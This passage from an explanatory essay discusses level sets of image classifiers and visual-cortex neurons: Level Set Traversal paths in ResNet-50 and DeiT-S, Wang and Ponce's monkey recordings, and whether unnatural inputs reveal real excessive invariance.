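3. Move 1 per cent of the way along what remains.
4. Take a small step that raises the probability of the source class, changing no colour value by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat up to 400 times, but stop if the probability falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

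One path started from an image of a goose and ended at an image that looks like a Scottish terrier. ResNet-50 classified every image along it as a goose with very high confidence. The table gives averages over about 1,000 source images with five targets each. DeiT-S is a vision transformer. "Distance" is the root-mean-square difference in colour values between the final image and the target. The last two columns give the average probability of the source class, first along straight lines from the source to the final images, then over triangles with the source and two final images as corners.

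| Model | Distance | Probability at source | On lines | In triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The level set hardly restricted the movement for the ordinary ResNet-50. With no restriction, moving 1 per cent of the remaining way 400 times would leave 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent, of the original distance. Two images of independent random pixels differ by about 0.41, so about 0.007 would remain, close to the measured 0.008. Removing one direction out of 150,528 usually changes the movement very little. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the part of the difference along it would typically be about 1/388 of the difference's length.

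The final images are adversarial examples. The new finding is that on straight lines between the source images and those from Level Set Traversal, the median probability of the source's class stayed close to 1. Balasubramanian and colleagues also made targeted adversarial examples by a standard method and drew straight lines from them to real photographs of the target class. Over 1,000 pairs, the median probability of that class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between.

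They describe the region of high probability as having a star-like substructure, with the source at the centre and an arm towards each target. A set is star-shaped around a point if the straight line from that point to every other point in the set stays inside the set. The whole region can't be star-shaped around the source, because it also contains the standard adversarial examples. The average of 0.56 in triangles for ResNet-50 also fits separate arms with gaps between them.

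The paths don't stay exactly on one level set. The step that raises the probability makes up for drift but can overshoot, and for two of the four models the average probability along the lines is higher than at the source. The paths still show large connected regions where the probability is high, which is enough to support the claim about insensitivity.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest why straight lines work so well in ReLU networks. If a line crosses n linear regions, a logit has at most n different gradients along it, so at least 150,528 − n input dimensions are perpendicular to all of them. Keeping all 1,000 logits constant is much harder. Each region can then rule out 1,000 dimensions, so the argument guarantees a direction perpendicular to every gradient only for lines that cross up to about 150 regions. The high-probability lines are therefore weaker evidence than Jacobsen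 and colleagues' images with 1,000 identical probabilities.

Adversarial training had seemingly opposite effects in the two studies, which tested different images. It made metamers more recognisable to people, but it also raised ResNet-50's average probability in the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though the probability at the source was lower. Feather and colleagues started from noise and matched all the activations at a stage, while the triangles contain mixtures of a source photograph and two images that look like other classes. A network can ignore fewer of the features that people use and still be too confident about such mixtures. Adversarial training also left more visible traces of the source in the final images, so it made the level sets harder to follow all the way to the target.

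### Level sets of neurons in visual cortex

Level sets also let us compare artificial units with real neurons. A neuron's firing rate is a function of the image, so the images that produce the same rate form a level set. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, used electrode recordings from monkey visual cortex, where each site picked up a single neuron or a small cluster. The sites were in V1, V4, and the posterior part of inferior temporal cortex (IT), three areas that visual signals reach in that order.

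A monkey can look at only a limited number of images, so the experiment used a generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a natural-looking image. A search guided by the firing rate first found an image that the site responded to strongly. Wang and Ponce then laid out a grid of images on a hemisphere around it, in the three main directions the search had moved, and measured the response to each. They interpolated between these responses and drew level curves at 21 values.

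Close to the highest response, the level set was usually a single loop. At lower values it reached the edge or broke into several pieces. Across the 90 maps, the level set tended to remain a single loop down to lower values at sites further along the hierarchy, with a correlation of −0.57 between the lowest single-loop value and the site's position. Many V1 maps had several peaks, while more of the IT maps had one isolated peak. Units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend from early to late layers, with a correlation of −0.59.

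These counts describe a two-dimensional slice, so two loops on the hemisphere may belong to one component in the full space, just as a flat cut through a ring doughnut can leave two separate circles. The trend is therefore evidence about how responses vary near a strong stimulus, but it doesn't give the number of components in the whole level set.

Along some loops, the image changed in a simple way. One IT site responded most to a reddish round object. Along the loop at 80 per cent of the highest response, the object went through the whole colour circle while its shape stayed about the same. The site also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. But Wang and Ponce found no simple description for the changes along most level sets. They suggest that a neuron responds to several features at once, so more of one can make up for less of another.

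For the artificial units they could search the generator's whole space. To find an image G(z) with activation c, they minimised

|f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), I*),

where I* is an image that strongly activates the unit and D measures how different two images look. A positive β keeps the result close to I*, and a negative β pushes it away. Local searches started at I* and global ones at random points. They ran 792,000 searches on 360 units in six layers.

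In every layer, the global searches found images further from I* than the local searches did. They went 1.53 and 1.62 times as far on average in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets have several components and that the peaks of later units are more isolated. Their conclusion assumes that a local search can reach every part of the component where it starts. A search that got stuck would give the same result, so the separation is likely but not proven.

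Within one component, they measured the ratio of the greatest to the smallest distance from the peak at the same activation. It was large in middle layers but averaged 1.77 just before the final layer. They conclude that a late unit behaves locally like an isotropic radial basis function, whose value depends only on the distance from a centre, but that one such function can't describe the unit globally. The local isotropy is only approximate. If the activation falls with the square of the distance, a ratio of 1.77 means it falls about three times as fast in the steepest direction as in the flattest.

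### Whether unnatural inputs matter

Almost all of a preimage lies far from any photograph. Moving along random null directions adds noise, and training on photographs doesn't require a network to handle noise. Similarly, the parabola network's errors outside its training square were not evidence that its answers inside were wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they found required inputs from outside the training distribution. One could therefore argue that strange preimages show how a network extrapolates but reveal little about how it classifies photographs.

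This objection seems right about the random-looking digits. A ten-class classifier has to divide its probability among the ten digits, and no division is correct for an image that contains no digit. As printed, neither of Pattichis and colleagues' algorithms keeps the pixel values within the range of a real image. Their result does show that a high probability isn't evidence that an image contains a digit, which matters to anyone who uses the probability to reject bad inputs. The result isn't evidence that the models misread real digits.

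The objection is weaker against the metamer experiments, because those experiments test whether models work like human perception, and a good model of human vision should respond to noise as people do. The results are strong evidence that these models lack some human invariances or have extra ones, but they don't show how often the models fail on photographs.

One reply is to consider only natural-looking images, as Wang and Ponce did with their generator. This leaves far fewer dimensions, but a classifier with 1,000 logits on a 4,096-dimensional space would still normally have preimages of dimension 3,096. Wang and Ponce found large and varied level sets even within this space. But they studied single units, and a unit can give the same output for two images that the rest of the network distinguishes. They also didn't test whether people would sort images from the same level set into different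 categories. The generator's images also aren't photographs, so the restriction answers only part of the objection.

The images from Level Set Traversal look like photographs but are unlikely inputs. Each contains a precisely calculated change that a camera would practically never produce by chance, and the images halfway along a straight line look like double exposures. These paths matter mainly when someone can choose the input. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an attack by Tramèr and others on a digit classifier with a proof of robustness, which guaranteed that for 87 per cent of test images no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the answer. Tramèr and others changed digits within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The guarantee still held, but the right answer had changed, and the classifier agreed with people only 60 per cent of the time.

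Excessive invariance can also cause errors on ordinary inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its output. Every point on the outer sphere is a valid input, so the preimage revealed errors that the accuracy test had missed. The digits without the extra pixel are a more practical example, since they are ordinary handwritten digits and a standard ResNet got nearly three quarters of them wrong. But the researchers had added the pixel themselves as a clue, so the experiment doesn't show how often real photographs contain such reliable shortcuts.

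A search among unaltered photographs would avoid the objection. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, or about 1.25 billion pairs, a quarter as many as the prompt pairs Nikolaou and colleagues compared. Pairs with nearly equal logits but different contents would be direct evidence of excessive invariance in ordinary use. If there were very few, the invariances found so far would matter mainly for security and for models of human vision.
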